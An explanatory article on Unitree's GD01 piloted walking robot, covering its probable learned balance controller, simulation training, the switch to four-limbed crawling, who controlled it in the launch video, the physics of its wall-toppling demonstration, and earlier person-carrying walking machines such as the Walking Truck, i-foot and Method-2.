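Unitree has not disclosed how the GD01's controller works. 吴 and 张 report that the company claims "dynamic balance control" for a 500 kg machine and real-time control that integrates the person and the machine. At the Hangzhou trade fair in September, staff mentioned a "transformation control algorithm", according to 东方财富网. Unitree's smaller humanoids use learned controllers, so the GD01 probably does too.

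Research on other robots shows how such a controller can work. Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks*, built one for a full-size humanoid that carries boxes. At each moment its neural network receives 114 numbers:

- three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, and three for how fast the body is rotating, from a motion sensor
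- 54 for the angles and speeds of the joints
- four for the command, which consists of forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate and body height
- 12 for the network's own previous output, and two for the current point in the stride
- 36 from a second, smaller network, the estimator

The robot cannot directly measure how fast its body is moving or how heavy its load is, so the estimator estimates both from a short history of sensor readings. For example, if the joints have followed the same commands as before but the body has tipped further, the load has probably changed.

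The main network then outputs 12 small corrections, one for each leg joint, to the joint angles that would hold the robot at the commanded height. The electronics at each joint apply a torque that grows with the difference between the target and measured angles, like a spring, and a second torque that resists fast movement, like a shock absorber. In a G1 simulation, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a knee stiffness of 150 N·m per radian, which gives about 13 N·m of torque for an error of 5 degrees. The network in that simulation issues new targets 50 times a second. At that rate the GD01 would get about 19 updates in one time constant, so computing speed is unlikely to limit its balance.

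The person steering can set the speed and turning rate with a joystick, while the controller moves the legs and keeps the machine balanced.

In an older approach, engineers write out the equations of motion and a program solves them repeatedly as the robot walks. Fu and colleagues think this can work in principle but is very sensitive to errors in the model, including a wrong value for the load. That sensitivity is a good reason to use a learned controller, or at least to add an estimator, in a vehicle that carries people of different weights.

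### Training in simulation

Engineers could not sensibly let the real GD01 fall thousands of times to train it. Simulated falls do no damage, and many copies of the robot can practise at once. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance* trains 1,024 simulated G1s in parallel, in attempts of up to 20 seconds, so each second of simulated time provides about 17 minutes of practice. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) uses 4,096.

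Fu and colleagues use a scoring rule with 24 terms. Keeping the body at the commanded height has the largest positive weight, followed by matching the commanded speed. The rule deducts points for slipping, stumbling and hard landings.

No simulation matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulation. They change the robot's mass and the friction of the floor, add errors to the sensor readings and shove the robot at random. A controller that works in all these versions is more likely to work on the real robot. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* varies the torso mass of its simulated G1s, which weigh about 33 kg, from 1 kg below normal to 3 kg above. The friction coefficient ranges from 0.3, roughly that of a slippery floor, to 1.0.

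That 4 kg range is about 12 per cent of the robot's weight. For the 420 kg GD01, the same percentage would be about 50 kg, the difference between a 50 kg pilot and a 100 kg one. Ordinary training methods should therefore be able to handle a pilot's weight, considered on its own.

*Walk the PLANC* tested walking on rough ground by comparing controllers for a G1 crossing stepping stones. The ordinary controller used Unitree's published scoring rule. When the researchers trained it directly on the full stepping-stone course, it stopped making progress and stood still. Their method adds guidance from a physical model of walking. On a level course of medium difficulty, the ordinary controller succeeded in about 93 per cent of attempts, while the new controller and two reduced versions of it succeeded in all of them.

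Ly and colleagues studied a similar problem with loads, using a service humanoid from the Vietnamese company VinRobotics. During training, they attached one end of a virtual spring to a random point near the robot's body or at arm's length, and fixed the other end in space. The spring pulled the robot down and twisted it, as a badly placed load would. The scoring rule did not penalise the robot for giving way a little under the pull.

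In simulation, this training helped the robot cope better with loads of up to about 15 kg at its centre, and with loads at the wrist, which mostly twist the body. The team also tested the walking part of the method in 4,096 simulated environments with stairs, slopes and rough ground. The full controller succeeded 70 per cent of the time overall and 30 per cent of the time on steps 22 to 28 cm high. For a version that could not adapt its stride rate, the figures were 57 and 21 per cent. These gains are useful for research, but a machine carrying a person would need to succeed almost every time.

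### A pilot who shifts about

Unlike a fixed load, a pilot leans, turns to look at things and grabs the frame when the floor moves. If a pilot's upper body weighs 50 kg and leans 20 cm to one side, the centre of mass of the whole 500 kg machine moves by 50 × 0.2 / 500 = 0.02 m, or 2 cm. If this small error went uncorrected for half a second, the capture point would be about 7.5 cm to the side, but a controller that updates 50 times a second should respond long before then.

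The timing of the pilot's movements could be a greater problem. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a sudden tilt, not much less than the time it takes the GD01's balance error to double. By the time a pilot leans against a tilt, the controller may already have corrected it, so the lean becomes a new disturbance. A belted seat helps by limiting how far the pilot can move. Engineers can also include a moving pilot in the simulation. Fu and colleagues do something similar by moving their robot's arms at random during training. They start with gentle movements because strong disturbances early in training often make the learning unstable.

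Off-centre loads are difficult even for four-legged robots. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) describes a test in which Unitree's Go2 robot dog carried up to eight 1 kg sandbags in a shopping basket, usually on the left side. The robot crossed a 3 m beam, as little as 8 cm wide, at 0.6 metres per second. The test compared controllers that received no information about the load with others that received an estimate or the true values. The sandbags were a much greater share of the Go2's weight than a pilot is of the GD01's, but unlike a pilot, they did not move by themselves.

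The launch film includes one real test of an uneven human load. Chee (2026), in *Unitree Unveils GD01; Transforming “Mecha” With Biped, Quadruped Modes*, observed that the machine stands fairly steadily while Wang climbs its right leg. A 75 kg person hanging 40 cm to one side would move the shared centre of mass by about 6 cm. The GD01 can stay balanced despite that shift when both feet are on the ground and some distance apart.

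Some viewers took the figure in the film for a dummy, which would be a fixed load and so easier to balance than a live pilot. 朱 reports that Zhou Guohui, who heads a science-education federation in Zhejiang, told Xinhua that the film showed stable two-legged walking and dynamic balance at about 500 kg. The film supports this for a few steps on level ground. Campbell, who saw the machine in June, describes "smooth, deliberate strides".

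### How it gets down on four limbs

In the film, the upright machine folds its legs and leans backward until its arms reach the ground behind it. It then walks with its chest facing up, like a person crab walking. The hands, which Chee describes as locked into a loose fist, serve as front feet. According to heise online, they cannot grip anything.

The machine may have to fall for a moment during this change, depending on how far it squats first. If it bends its knees deeply and pushes them forward, its centre of mass can stay above its feet while the torso leans back. The hands then touch the ground before the robot begins to tip, and it could stop safely at any point. If it leans back from a higher position, its centre of mass passes behind its heels before the hands reach the ground, and the arms have to break its fall. The folded legs suggest that it squats deeply, but Unitree has not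 released any measurements that would confirm this.

Getting up again is probably harder. The arms have to push the body forward until its weight is over the feet, and then the bent legs have to lift the whole machine. Chee, heise online and Notebookcheck describe the change from two legs to four, but none mentions the machine standing up again. The trade fair staff told 东方财富网 that it could switch stably between its forms.

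*REACH*, a 2026 paper on a humanoid that crawls through confined spaces, shows why the change between walking and crawling needs its own controller. The researchers trained one controller for walking and another for crawling, but switching directly between them was unreliable because neither had been trained on the positions in between. They added a third controller that follows a five-second sequence from crawling to a deep squat. The robot brings its legs under its body, rests on one foot and one knee while it lifts both hands, and then settles into the squat. The researchers also trained this controller for the move back down to crawling, because the hands and feet meet the ground differently in each direction and reversing the sequence would not have been enough.

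*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, also from 2026, describes another method, using Unitree's Go1 and Go2 robot dogs. The researchers added one term to the scoring rule to reward a chosen forward or backward tilt of the body, and the dogs learned to walk on either their front or back legs. The robot can tip from all fours onto its front legs without a separate controller. However, training for walking on the back legs starts with the robot already upright, so the paper does not show how a machine like the GD01 would stand up.

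The humanoid in *REACH* crawls facing the ground, as people do. Unitree has not explained why the GD01 faces up, but the pilot's position is a likely reason. If the machine leaned forward onto its hands, the pilot would hang face down in the belts, above the obstacles it was climbing over. When it leans back, the pilot lies in the seat.

This is still an awkward way to travel. Chee and Notebookcheck both noticed that the seat is fixed to the cabin and tips back with it, so the pilot ends up looking at the sky. If the arms lead, as Chee's term "forelegs" implies, the pilot also travels head first. A seat that swivelled to stay level would be more comfortable, but it would add weight and move the pilot's mass during the change. Cameras and a screen would be a lighter way to show the pilot the ground ahead.

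### What four contacts add

With four limbs on the ground, the support area stretches from the feet to the hands. Unitree has not published the dimensions, so the next table uses assumed ones. The feet are 35 cm long and 15 cm wide, with their outer edges 55 cm apart. In four-legged mode, the hands and feet form a rectangle 1.5 m long and 0.7 m wide, and the centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground. The last two columns give the slope at which the machine would tip over while standing still with its body square to the ground.

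| Contacts | Support area | Tips lengthways at | Tips sideways at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two feet | 0.19 m² | 7° | 11° |
| Four limbs | 1.05 m² | 47° | 27° |

On two legs, the GD01 can partly offset its disadvantage on a hill by leaning into the slope. But when it lifts one foot, its support area shrinks to that of the other foot, about 0.05 m². On four limbs, it can lift one at a time and keep three on the ground, which leaves about half of the support rectangle formed by all four. If it moves slowly enough this way, it can stop mid-stride without falling.

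This advantage depends on the gait. A trotting robot lifts two diagonally opposite limbs at once, which leaves only a narrow strip of support between the other two, so it needs dynamic balance again. A lower body also falls faster once it starts to tip. At a height of 0.7 m, the time constant is the same as the G1's. Still, the machine has to tip much further before it falls.

### Does it drop to four limbs when it loses balance?

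Notebookcheck wrote that the GD01 drops onto its back and continues with four limbs if it is in danger of losing its balance. razomua.media's *$573,000 for a pilot seat* makes the same claim, adds that this happens "automatically", and calls it a real engineering solution for a robot of this weight.

Neither quotes Unitree on this. Notebookcheck cites only the company's YouTube video. razomua.media relies on heise online for other details, but heise online writes only that the robot can move on four limbs "if necessary". Chee, heise online, Christian and Live Science don't describe a stumble or a push before the machine goes down, so the film seems to show a planned manoeuvre.

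The timing also makes the claim doubtful. Suppose the GD01 leans back 4 degrees, which moves its centre of mass 10 cm, and does nothing to correct it. In the pendulum model, it reaches a lean of 30 degrees after about a second and hits the ground after about a second and a half. 朱 says the planned change takes "seconds", as do 吴 and 张. An emergency version would have to be considerably faster, and the arms would have to absorb the landing. It would also help only in a backward fall, because in a forward fall the pilot would be between the machine and the ground.

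A controller could learn to catch some backward falls this way, which would be a sensible feature for Unitree to develop. To show that the GD01 has it, the company would have to film the machine being pushed or tripped.

### Stairs, slopes and rubble

Unitree's claims for the two modes go well beyond what it has filmed. The company intends the two-legged mode for city streets and the four-legged mode for difficult ground, which according to 吴 and 张 includes mountains, ruins, stairs and slopes. In September Wang added that the machine was for tasks in the wild, according to *王兴兴回应售价390万元载人机甲* (2026), a report from the Henan newspaper 大河报. Fast Company wrote that four points of contact keep the GD01 stable on rough ground that would tip a two-legged machine. The physics is reasonable, but the launch film shows both modes only on flat ground.

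It remains to be shown whether the GD01 can climb ordinary stairs. A staircase with steps 17 cm high and 28 cm deep slopes at about 31 degrees. By the estimate in the table, the GD01 would not tip over lengthways on that slope in four-legged mode. A 17 cm step is small for a machine 2.7 m tall, which would help it climb on two legs. But human feet scaled up to that height would be about 40 cm long, so part of the foot would hang over the edge of the step, and the sole could slip if it tilted. Ly and colleagues calculate that a sole loses all its grip at a tilt of about 31 degrees when the friction coefficient is 0.6. The GD01's fists would fit on the steps more easily, which may be one reason to climb on four limbs.

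The machine also has to find where to put each foot. The Go1 and Go2 robots in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* use a depth camera to map the height of the ground. They change from a walk or trot to a bound or gallop when they come to a gap or obstacle. Ly and colleagues also use depth images. Unitree has not said whether the GD01 has cameras that can do this, or where they would point once the machine is on its back.

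Rubble is harder still, because a block that looks solid can roll or sink when a hand presses on it. The four limbs share 500 kg, so each carries about 125 kg on average, and more when one is in the air. Unitree's robot dogs put far less weight on each foot, so their success on rough ground is weak evidence that the GD01 can handle it. A video of the GD01 climbing one flight of stairs with a load in the seat would be better evidence than any claim so far.

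## The demonstration video: who was driving and what the wall test shows

Unitree's one-minute launch film shows the GD01 with an empty cabin, with Wang Xingxing climbing aboard, and with a helmeted figure in the seat. Whenever the machine walks, someone outside is probably controlling it with a handheld controller. The table lists the main scenes, not strictly in order.

| Scene | In the cabin | Who or what controls the robot |
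|---|---|---|
| Opening shots | Nobody | An operator outside |
| Boarding | Wang, after climbing the leg | Nobody steers; the machine holds its stance |
| Walking on two legs | A figure in a racing suit and helmet, most likely a dummy | Most likely an operator outside |
| Knocking over the wall | Probably nobody | Most likely an operator outside |
| Walking on four limbs | Nobody | An operator outside |

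Live Science noticed that the machine is remotely controlled in the opening shots, with no one in the cockpit. A living person is certainly aboard only in the scene where Wang climbs into the seat, and the machine stands in place while he does.

In the walking scene that follows, the figure in the seat is a dummy, according to heise online. Notebookcheck and Stuff agree, but with less certainty. Stuff adds that the figure hardly moves, that the film has no close-up of the controls, and that no human shape is visible in the cabin during the four-legged walk.

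Other outlets took the figure for Wang. Hu, Cheng, Circuit Digest's *Unitree Unveils $650,000 Pilotable Mecha Robot* (2026) and Bild's *Unitree Launches the GD01 Pilotable Mecha Suit* all describe him operating the machine. Bild describes him driving down a city street and looking into second-floor windows, though a machine 2.7 metres tall would be too short for that on most streets. Cheng, Bild and Circuit Digest don't mention the helmeted figure. They probably assumed, as many viewers would, that the man who climbed in was still there in the next shot. Euronews' *China’s Unitree unveils transformable humanoid ‘mecha’ robot with cockpit* (2026) is more careful and says only that Wang climbed in before the machine walked.

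The figure in the video was probably a dummy, since the outlets that looked closely at it agree. heise online could not tell whether Unitree used one because nobody there dared to ride or because of insurance. A dummy is also a sensible choice for early tests of any vehicle.

The dummy's weight matters more than why it was used. If it weighed as much as an adult, the film shows the GD01 walking at its full advertised weight of about 500 kg. If it was a light shop-window mannequin, the machine was carrying little more than its own 420 kg. The cabin was empty when the machine was on four limbs, so it then weighed about 80 kg less than the advertised figure.

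### Was Wang aboard when the wall fell?

Two accounts disagree on whether the robot had a pilot when it knocked down the wall. According to Fast Company, Wang climbed in, walked around and destroyed the wall with one punch. According to Circuit Digest, the robot knocked over the blocks without a pilot.

Wang was probably not aboard when the wall fell. Circuit Digest describes an empty seat in that scene, which a writer is unlikely to have invented because it contradicts what the film seems to show. Fast Company's account merges several scenes into one continuous event. Circuit Digest is not an ideal source either, because its short article also puts Wang at the controls in the street.

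### What "real time" means

If the footage runs at real speed, as Cheng reports, viewers can judge the GD01's pace from it. At the 5 km/h listed in Unitree's prospectus, the robot would cover 83 metres in a minute. The one-minute film must show much less walking than that, because boarding, the wall test and the change of posture take up part of it.

Footage can run at its true speed and still come from many attempts. heise online's *Unitree G1 robot moves faster on wheels* makes this point about an earlier Unitree video. Nobody outside the company knew how often the robot had repeated a movement before a good take, according to the article. The same applies to the GD01. A cut between two shots can also hide a change of occupant, a new battery or a repair.

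In October, Unitree's new H2-X humanoid failed a side flip during a live demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A day earlier, the company had released a video of the robot kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and doing a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 metres high. The accident means that a clean Unitree video is weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds. It is not evidence that the GD01 falls often, because a flip is far harder than a slow walk.

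### Steering with a joystick

According to 吴 and 张, the pilot steers with a joystick, but heise online found that the machine in the film had no cockpit controls and that someone was driving it remotely.

The two accounts may describe different stages of the same machine. Unitree could be planning to fit a joystick to the version it sells. The joystick could also be part of a handheld controller that a pilot could carry into the seat. The machine would then respond the same way whether the pilot was inside or standing nearby, and the cabin would need no built-in controls.

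*Basic Motion Command*, a manual from another robot maker, Rainbow Robotics, describes this kind of driving. The left stick moves the robot forward, back or sideways, and the right stick turns it. A learned controller handles the walking, and in one mode it uses a camera to adapt to uneven ground. The operator can also use a screen to set the maximum speed, the body height and how high the feet lift.

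Two control sticks that each move along two axes can send four numbers at once, enough to set a forward speed, a sideways speed, a turning rate and one more setting, such as body height. If the software controls 12 leg joints and updates each one 50 times a second, it issues 600 joint targets every second. A person couldn't set that many by hand and would react too slowly to keep the machine balanced.

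The pilot of a GD01 would therefore choose where to go, how fast, and when to change posture or strike something, while the software would place the feet and keep the machine upright. *扔掉遥控器* (谢, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the same arrangement for smaller humanoids at sports events. Engineers behind the robots give commands such as "forward" or "change mode", and the robots work out their own leg movements.

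Films usually imagine more direct control. *无人机已经是优等生，机器人为什么还要载人* (冯, 2026), an essay on why robots should carry people at all, uses the Power Loader from *Aliens* as an example. Its driver, Ripley, puts her hands and feet into the controls, and when she fights, the machine's limbs follow hers with greater strength.

A joystick can't give a pilot that kind of control over two arms. A G1-style arm has several joints, and the joystick's four numbers are too few to direct both arms while also steering the legs. The simplest solution would be to store a set of movements and assign each one a button. The blow at the wall could have been one of these, or the operator could have fixed the arms in position and walked the machine forward. Unitree has not explained how the machine struck the wall.

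### Cameras, emergency stop and autonomy

The video doesn't show whether the GD01 uses a camera to detect the ground. Without one, the controller has to estimate the surface from joint angles and body tilt, which can be enough on a flat floor. On stairs or rubble, it would detect an obstacle only when the robot hit it. A pilot would have trouble helping because the seat is in the chest, well above the feet. An operator standing to one side may have a better view.

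Unitree has also not described an emergency stop. On many machines, an emergency stop cuts the power. In mid-stride that would make the GD01 fall, so it needs a stop that lets it put both feet down and perhaps squat before the motors switch off. If the GD01 can be operated remotely, the designers also have to decide what it does when it loses the radio signal. If the pilot and someone outside both have controllers, one of them has to have priority.

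Unitree has not claimed that the GD01 can navigate on its own. 谢 places most of today's humanoids at an early stage of L2 on an autonomy scale that runs to L5. In cars, L2 means that the vehicle can steer and adjust its speed while a driver constantly supervises. The GD01 ranks no higher in the video. Its software handles the walking, but it shows no sign of choosing a route or avoiding obstacles.

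谢 reports that 40 per cent of the robots at China's second half-marathon for humanoids, in 2026, navigated by themselves. Two teams from the electronics company Honor entered robots called Lightning. The remotely operated one finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, and the autonomous one in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The organisers multiplied the times of remotely operated robots by 1.2, so the autonomous robot won.

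The human operator's advantage was only about 4 per cent. But a race course is a known route with a clear goal, whereas Unitree says the GD01 is for ruins and mountains. 谢 writes that robots can complete close to 100 per cent of tasks in a fixed setting but do much worse in an unfamiliar one.

### How much force the wall needed

The wall's blocks had no mortar between them, so what looks like the film's most impressive test of strength was easier than it appears.

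Treat the wall as one rigid slab of mass m and thickness t. To fall, it has to pivot about the bottom edge on its far side. Its weight, mg, acts through the middle of the slab, a distance t/2 from that edge, so it resists tipping with a turning effect of mgt/2. A horizontal push F at height y has a turning effect of Fy. The wall starts to tip when the two are equal:

F = mgt/(2y)

Unitree has published no dimensions for the wall, so the example uses assumed ones. Fifty hollow concrete blocks of 17 kg each, stacked ten high and five wide, make a wall about 1.9 metres high, 2 metres wide and 0.19 metres thick, with a mass of 850 kg. If the robot pushes at a height of 1.5 metres, the force is

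850 × 9.8 × 0.19 / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 530 N

This is the weight of about 54 kg, or only 11 per cent of the loaded GD01's weight. Two adults leaning on the wall could probably push it over.

The push doesn't have to last long, either. The force needed falls as the wall tilts, reaching zero at just under 6 degrees. By then the point of contact has moved about 15 cm, and the wall will fall under its own weight. The total energy required is about 40 joules, enough to lift a 4 kg bag by one metre. An empty GD01 walking at 5 km/h has about 400 joules of kinetic energy, so it could knock the wall down by walking into it with its arms held still.

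Stuff's joke that a well-aimed kettlebell would do the same job slightly understates what the robot did. A 16 kg kettlebell thrown at 5 metres per second has 200 joules of kinetic energy, but if it hit this wall at the same height and didn't bounce, it would transfer only about 7 joules to the wall as a whole. It would be more likely to knock out a few blocks and bring down whatever was resting on them.

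Loose blocks can also slide, which the rigid model ignores. If the fist hits a single block with two more stacked above it, and the friction coefficient is 0.6, pushing that block out takes roughly 500 N, nearly the same as tipping the whole slab. A real dry-stacked wall would probably partly slide and partly tip.

Mortar makes the wall harder to tip because the bottom joint has to crack open first on the side facing the robot. The joint's resistance to being pulled open varies a great deal, but 0.2 newtons per square millimetre is a reasonable value for ordinary work. Reinforcement has a much larger effect. Builders can run steel bars up through the hollow blocks, anchor them in the foundation and fill the holes with concrete. The wall then can't tip until the steel stretches. The last row of the table assumes three bars, each 12 mm thick.

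| Wall of the same size | Force needed at 1.5 m | Compared with the loaded GD01's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-stacked | 530 N | 11% |
| With mortar | about 1,800 N | 36% |
| With mortar and steel bars | about 10,000 N | 200% |

The GD01 might knock down the mortared wall by hitting it or leaning on it hard. It could not push over the reinforced wall, because its feet would slip first. With a friction coefficient of 0.6 between its soles and the ground, the loaded machine can push steadily with at most about 2,900 N. Side walls, a floor or a roof often support walls in buildings, which can make them even harder to push over.

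Campbell writes that the GD01's fists are powerful enough to knock down walls. They can knock down a dry-stacked wall, but so could a much weaker machine.

### What the wall shows about balance

The GD01 was still standing after the wall fell, which is the more useful result. When the robot pushes on the wall, the wall pushes back with equal force, well above the robot's feet. As the wall begins to tip, this force exerts a backward torque on the robot of mgt/2, or about 790 N·m. The torque is the same at any push height, because a higher push has more leverage but needs proportionally less force.

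An empty 420 kg GD01 has to keep its centre of mass about 19 cm in front of the point where the ground supports it to withstand 790 N·m without tipping backward. That is probably more than its ankles can manage alone, so it would have to lean into the wall or put one foot behind the other. When the wall gives way, the robot is leaning 19 cm too far forward and has to take a step quickly.

To give the assumed wall just enough energy to topple with a fast blow, the robot has to deliver an impulse of about 190 newton-seconds, which changes its own speed by nearly half a metre per second. This moves its capture point, the place where it would have to step to come to rest, back by about 17 cm. If the robot was walking forward at the time, the blow would only slow it down.

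In either case, the controller must correct a balance error of somewhat under 20 cm, if the wall was as heavy as assumed. That is a significant disturbance for a machine of this size, and the GD01 handled it at least once. The film doesn't show how many attempts this took. A more informative test would use a wall of known weight, or a padded post with a force sensor, and show every attempt in one continuous shot.

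### Why a person drives it

Many machines already operate without a driver. 冯 points out that industrial drones can take off, inspect a site, avoid obstacles and return by themselves, while people set the tasks and handle problems. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu has run driverless mining trucks commercially since 2008. By October 2025 it had deployed more than 900, which had moved over 10 billion tonnes of material.

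Those trucks repeat the same job on fixed routes, while Unitree intends the GD01 for unfamiliar ground and changing tasks. A person is still much better at deciding whether a slope is safe or which block to move first.

This is a reason to have a driver, but the driver can make the same decisions from outside the machine, as the film shows. Notebookcheck cites Reddit users who saw no clear purpose for the person in the cage if the GD01 runs remotely or semi-autonomously. heise online suspects that the space is really for goods, and that Unitree put a human figure there to make the robot look more like a mecha. The seat makes most sense if the person needs to travel, which fits Unitree's description of the GD01 as a vehicle.

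Wang has given a rough measure of when humanoids could work without detailed human direction. He told Campbell that the turning point will come when a robot can carry out 80 per cent of spoken requests in a setting that is 80 per cent unfamiliar. He expects this to take two to ten years and thinks large-scale commercial use can follow gradually.

An 80 per cent success rate would be a great advance for a household robot, which can often try again after dropping a towel, but it is low for a vehicle. If a journey takes five requests, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the robot completes it only about a third of the time. A GD01 with someone inside would need to be far more reliable, so it may need a driver for longer than Wang's forecast suggests.

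A general-purpose AI model might take over part of the driver's work. On 25 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a trial in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only its notes and the code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

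A score in this trial is not directly comparable with Wang's 80 per cent, because the robot is simulated and the models have practised each kind of task.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks that involve navigating and handling objects when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. The GD01 divides the work between its pilot and its software in the same way.

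*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, lists long delays between commands among the current limits of language models that operate robots, along with doubts about their reliability where safety is at stake. The GD01's balance error doubles in about a quarter of a second, so a model that pauses for even one second between commands could take over the joystick but would still need a separate controller to keep the machine upright.

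## Earlier walking machines that carried a person

Unitree calls the GD01 "the world's first production-ready manned mecha" in the English post that ForkLog reproduces. Earlier machines have also been called firsts. In 2016 the chairman of a South Korean company called its Method-2 the first manned two-legged robot, and Tech Briefs describes Prosthesis, a four-legged Canadian machine finished in 2017, as the first fully operational mech suit.

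Unitree presents the GD01 as a machine that carries a person, walks on two legs, balances dynamically, changes posture, is for sale, and is in series production or ready for it. Carrying a person is the oldest of these. Engineers in the United States had done it by the end of the 1960s, although Bild writes that the GD01 differs from earlier attempts because a person climbs inside and drives it.

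### Machines that copy the pilot's limbs

Ralph Mosher, an engineer at General Electric, developed the four-legged Walking Truck for the US Army. According to *GE Walking Truck 1968* (2012), the operator controlled the front legs with their hands and the rear legs with their feet. The controls pushed back so the operator could feel when a leg met resistance.

Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website about old visions of the future, quotes a description of the Walking Truck from Popular Science in March 1969. The truck weighed 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg), walked at up to 8 km/h and carried 500 pounds (about 230 kg). It could also balance on two of its legs. A 90-horsepower petrol engine drove a hydraulic pump, and the controls needed no electronics. On these figures, the truck was faster than the GD01, which Unitree lists at 5 km/h, and carried nearly three times the weight of the GD01's pilot.

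The machine's weak point was its operator, who had to coordinate all four legs and tired after about 15 minutes. In the indoor tests, an overhead crane seems to have kept the machine from falling. Mosher wrote in *Exploring the Potential of a Quadruped* (1969) that any new programme should extend the machine's abilities and show that it was practical in the field. But according to GE's company history, it never got beyond the laboratory. It is now in an army museum in Virginia.

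The Canadian engineer Jonathan Tippett used the same idea half a century later in Prosthesis, a machine he designed for racing. The pilot wears a frame that measures the movements of their arms and legs, and the machine repeats them on a larger scale. It is 4 m high and 5.5 m wide, weighs 4,000 kg and has no computerised control system, according to *Prosthesis*, a page from eatART, the Vancouver arts group where the project began.

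Its builders write in Fluid Power Journal that a 350 kg lithium-ion battery runs two electric motors, which drive two hydraulic pumps with a total output of about 200 horsepower. Tippett told Design Engineering that Prosthesis can reach 30 km/h and run for up to two hours, though probably not both at once. At 175 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would hold about 61 kilowatt-hours. That would last 22 minutes at the full 170 kilowatts that Design Engineering gives, or two hours at an average of about 30 kilowatts.

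Tippett's company, now called Exosapien Technologies, opened pilot training to the public in autumn 2020 and hopes to start a racing league. It still has only one flagship prototype on show.

The Walking Truck and Prosthesis could rely on a person's reflexes because they stood on four widely spaced feet. Relying on a pilot's reflexes would not work for the GD01 in two-legged mode, because its balance error doubles in about a quarter of a second and the pilot would need most of that time to react.

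### Two-legged carriers of the 2000s

Engineers at Waseda University in Tokyo used a computer to balance the WL-16, a walking robot from 2003. *Adaptive walking pattern generation and balance control of the passenger-carrying biped robot* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2011) calls it the world's first two-legged walking robot able to carry a person. It was essentially a seat on legs, about 1.2 m tall and 56 kg with its battery.

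Each leg consisted of six electric struts that lengthened and shortened to move the foot, like the struts under a flight simulator's cabin. Because the struts shared the load, the leg could be both light and stiff. The Waseda team's 2004 paper, *Realization of dynamic human-carrying walking by a biped locomotor*, reported that the team had completed walking tests with a person aboard.

Later versions could carry an adult of up to 60 kg, according to Demirel. The Engineer describes one of them, the WL-16RIII, which Waseda developed with the robot maker tmsuk. The rider had two joysticks, and the computer used an 850 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary desktop processor of the time. The team wanted a pair of legs that could climb stairs and carry whatever users needed to mount on them. *Biped Robot Research at Waseda University* (Hashimoto and Takanishi, 2015) still lists the WL-16 among the university's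 latest robots, but it did not become a product.

Toyota (2004) announced a much taller machine, the i-foot, for the 2005 World Exposition in Japan. It stood 2.36 m tall, about 35 cm shorter than the GD01, and had an egg-shaped cabin on two legs that bent backward like a bird's. The passenger set the speed and direction with a joystick, and the robot could climb stairs.

Takagi (2007), who managed Toyota's robot division, writes that the i-foot began as a side project of young engineers who had grown up with *Gundam*, a Japanese animated series about piloted robots. The exposition team put on 2,550 shows with the i-foot and Toyota's musical robots in 180 days, or about 14 a day. This is a far longer public record than the GD01 has.

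The legs of Toyota's i-foot folded to bring the seat close to the ground, whereas Wang had to climb the GD01's leg. Toyota tested the i-foot's shell in simulations and real crashes to see how well it would protect the passenger in a fall. Unitree has published no such tests. But the i-foot carried at most 60 kg, too little for many adults, and Toyota did not put it on sale.

The South Korean research university KAIST showed its HUBO FX-1 at the 2005 APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific governments. The passenger used a foothold to get on and steered with a joystick, according to *Experimental Realization of Dynamic Walking for a Human-Riding Biped Robot, HUBO FX-1*. KAIST designed it for passengers of up to 100 kg and left out an internal battery to save weight.

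The Japanese research centre fuRo built another two-legged carrier, described in fuRo's *core*, as a first step towards a vehicle that disabled and elderly people could use. It had payload racks instead of a seat and could walk while carrying up to 100 kg.

| Robot | Height | Own weight | Maximum load | Walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WL-16 | 1.2 m | 56 kg | 60 kg in a later version | – |
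| i-foot | 2.36 m | 200 kg | 60 kg | 1.35 km/h |
| HUBO FX-1 | 1.99 m | 180 kg | 100 kg | 0.9 km/h in tests |
| core | 1.92 m | 230 kg | 100 kg | – |
| GD01 | about 2.7 m | 420 kg | no maximum given; about 80 kg for the pilot | 5 km/h |

The older robots carried more for their weight. The i-foot could carry 30 per cent of its own weight, core 43 per cent and the HUBO FX-1 56 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent for the GD01 with its pilot. The older robots had no arms or heavy cage, whereas the GD01 needs strong arms to walk on all fours. The GD01's clear advantage is speed, which is nearly four times the i-foot's if it reaches its listed speed with a pilot aboard.

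### Method-2

The closest predecessor in appearance is the Method-2, which Hankook Mirae Technology showed near Seoul in December 2016. It had two legs, two arms and a cockpit in its chest. It was 4 m tall and weighed 1.5 tonnes, according to the AFP report *Avatar-style S. Korean manned robot takes first baby steps* (2016). Each arm weighed 130 kg and copied the movements of the pilot's arm.

Yang Jin-ho, the company's chairman, said he had invested 242 billion won, or about $200 million, since 2014. He planned to have the robot ready for sale by the end of 2017 at around 10 billion won ($8.3 million). But the Method-2 drew its power through a cable and was still unsteady on its feet.

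Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, tried the Method-2 at a company conference in March 2017. He waved its arms, but the robot took no steps and hung from a ceiling tether, according to Live Science's *Watch Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Control a Giant Mech Robot*. A year later, the broadcaster CNBC filmed it shuffling forward, still in a harness. Engineers, rather than the pilot, controlled the legs remotely, according to Gizmodo's *The Method-2 Looks as Menacing as Ever*.

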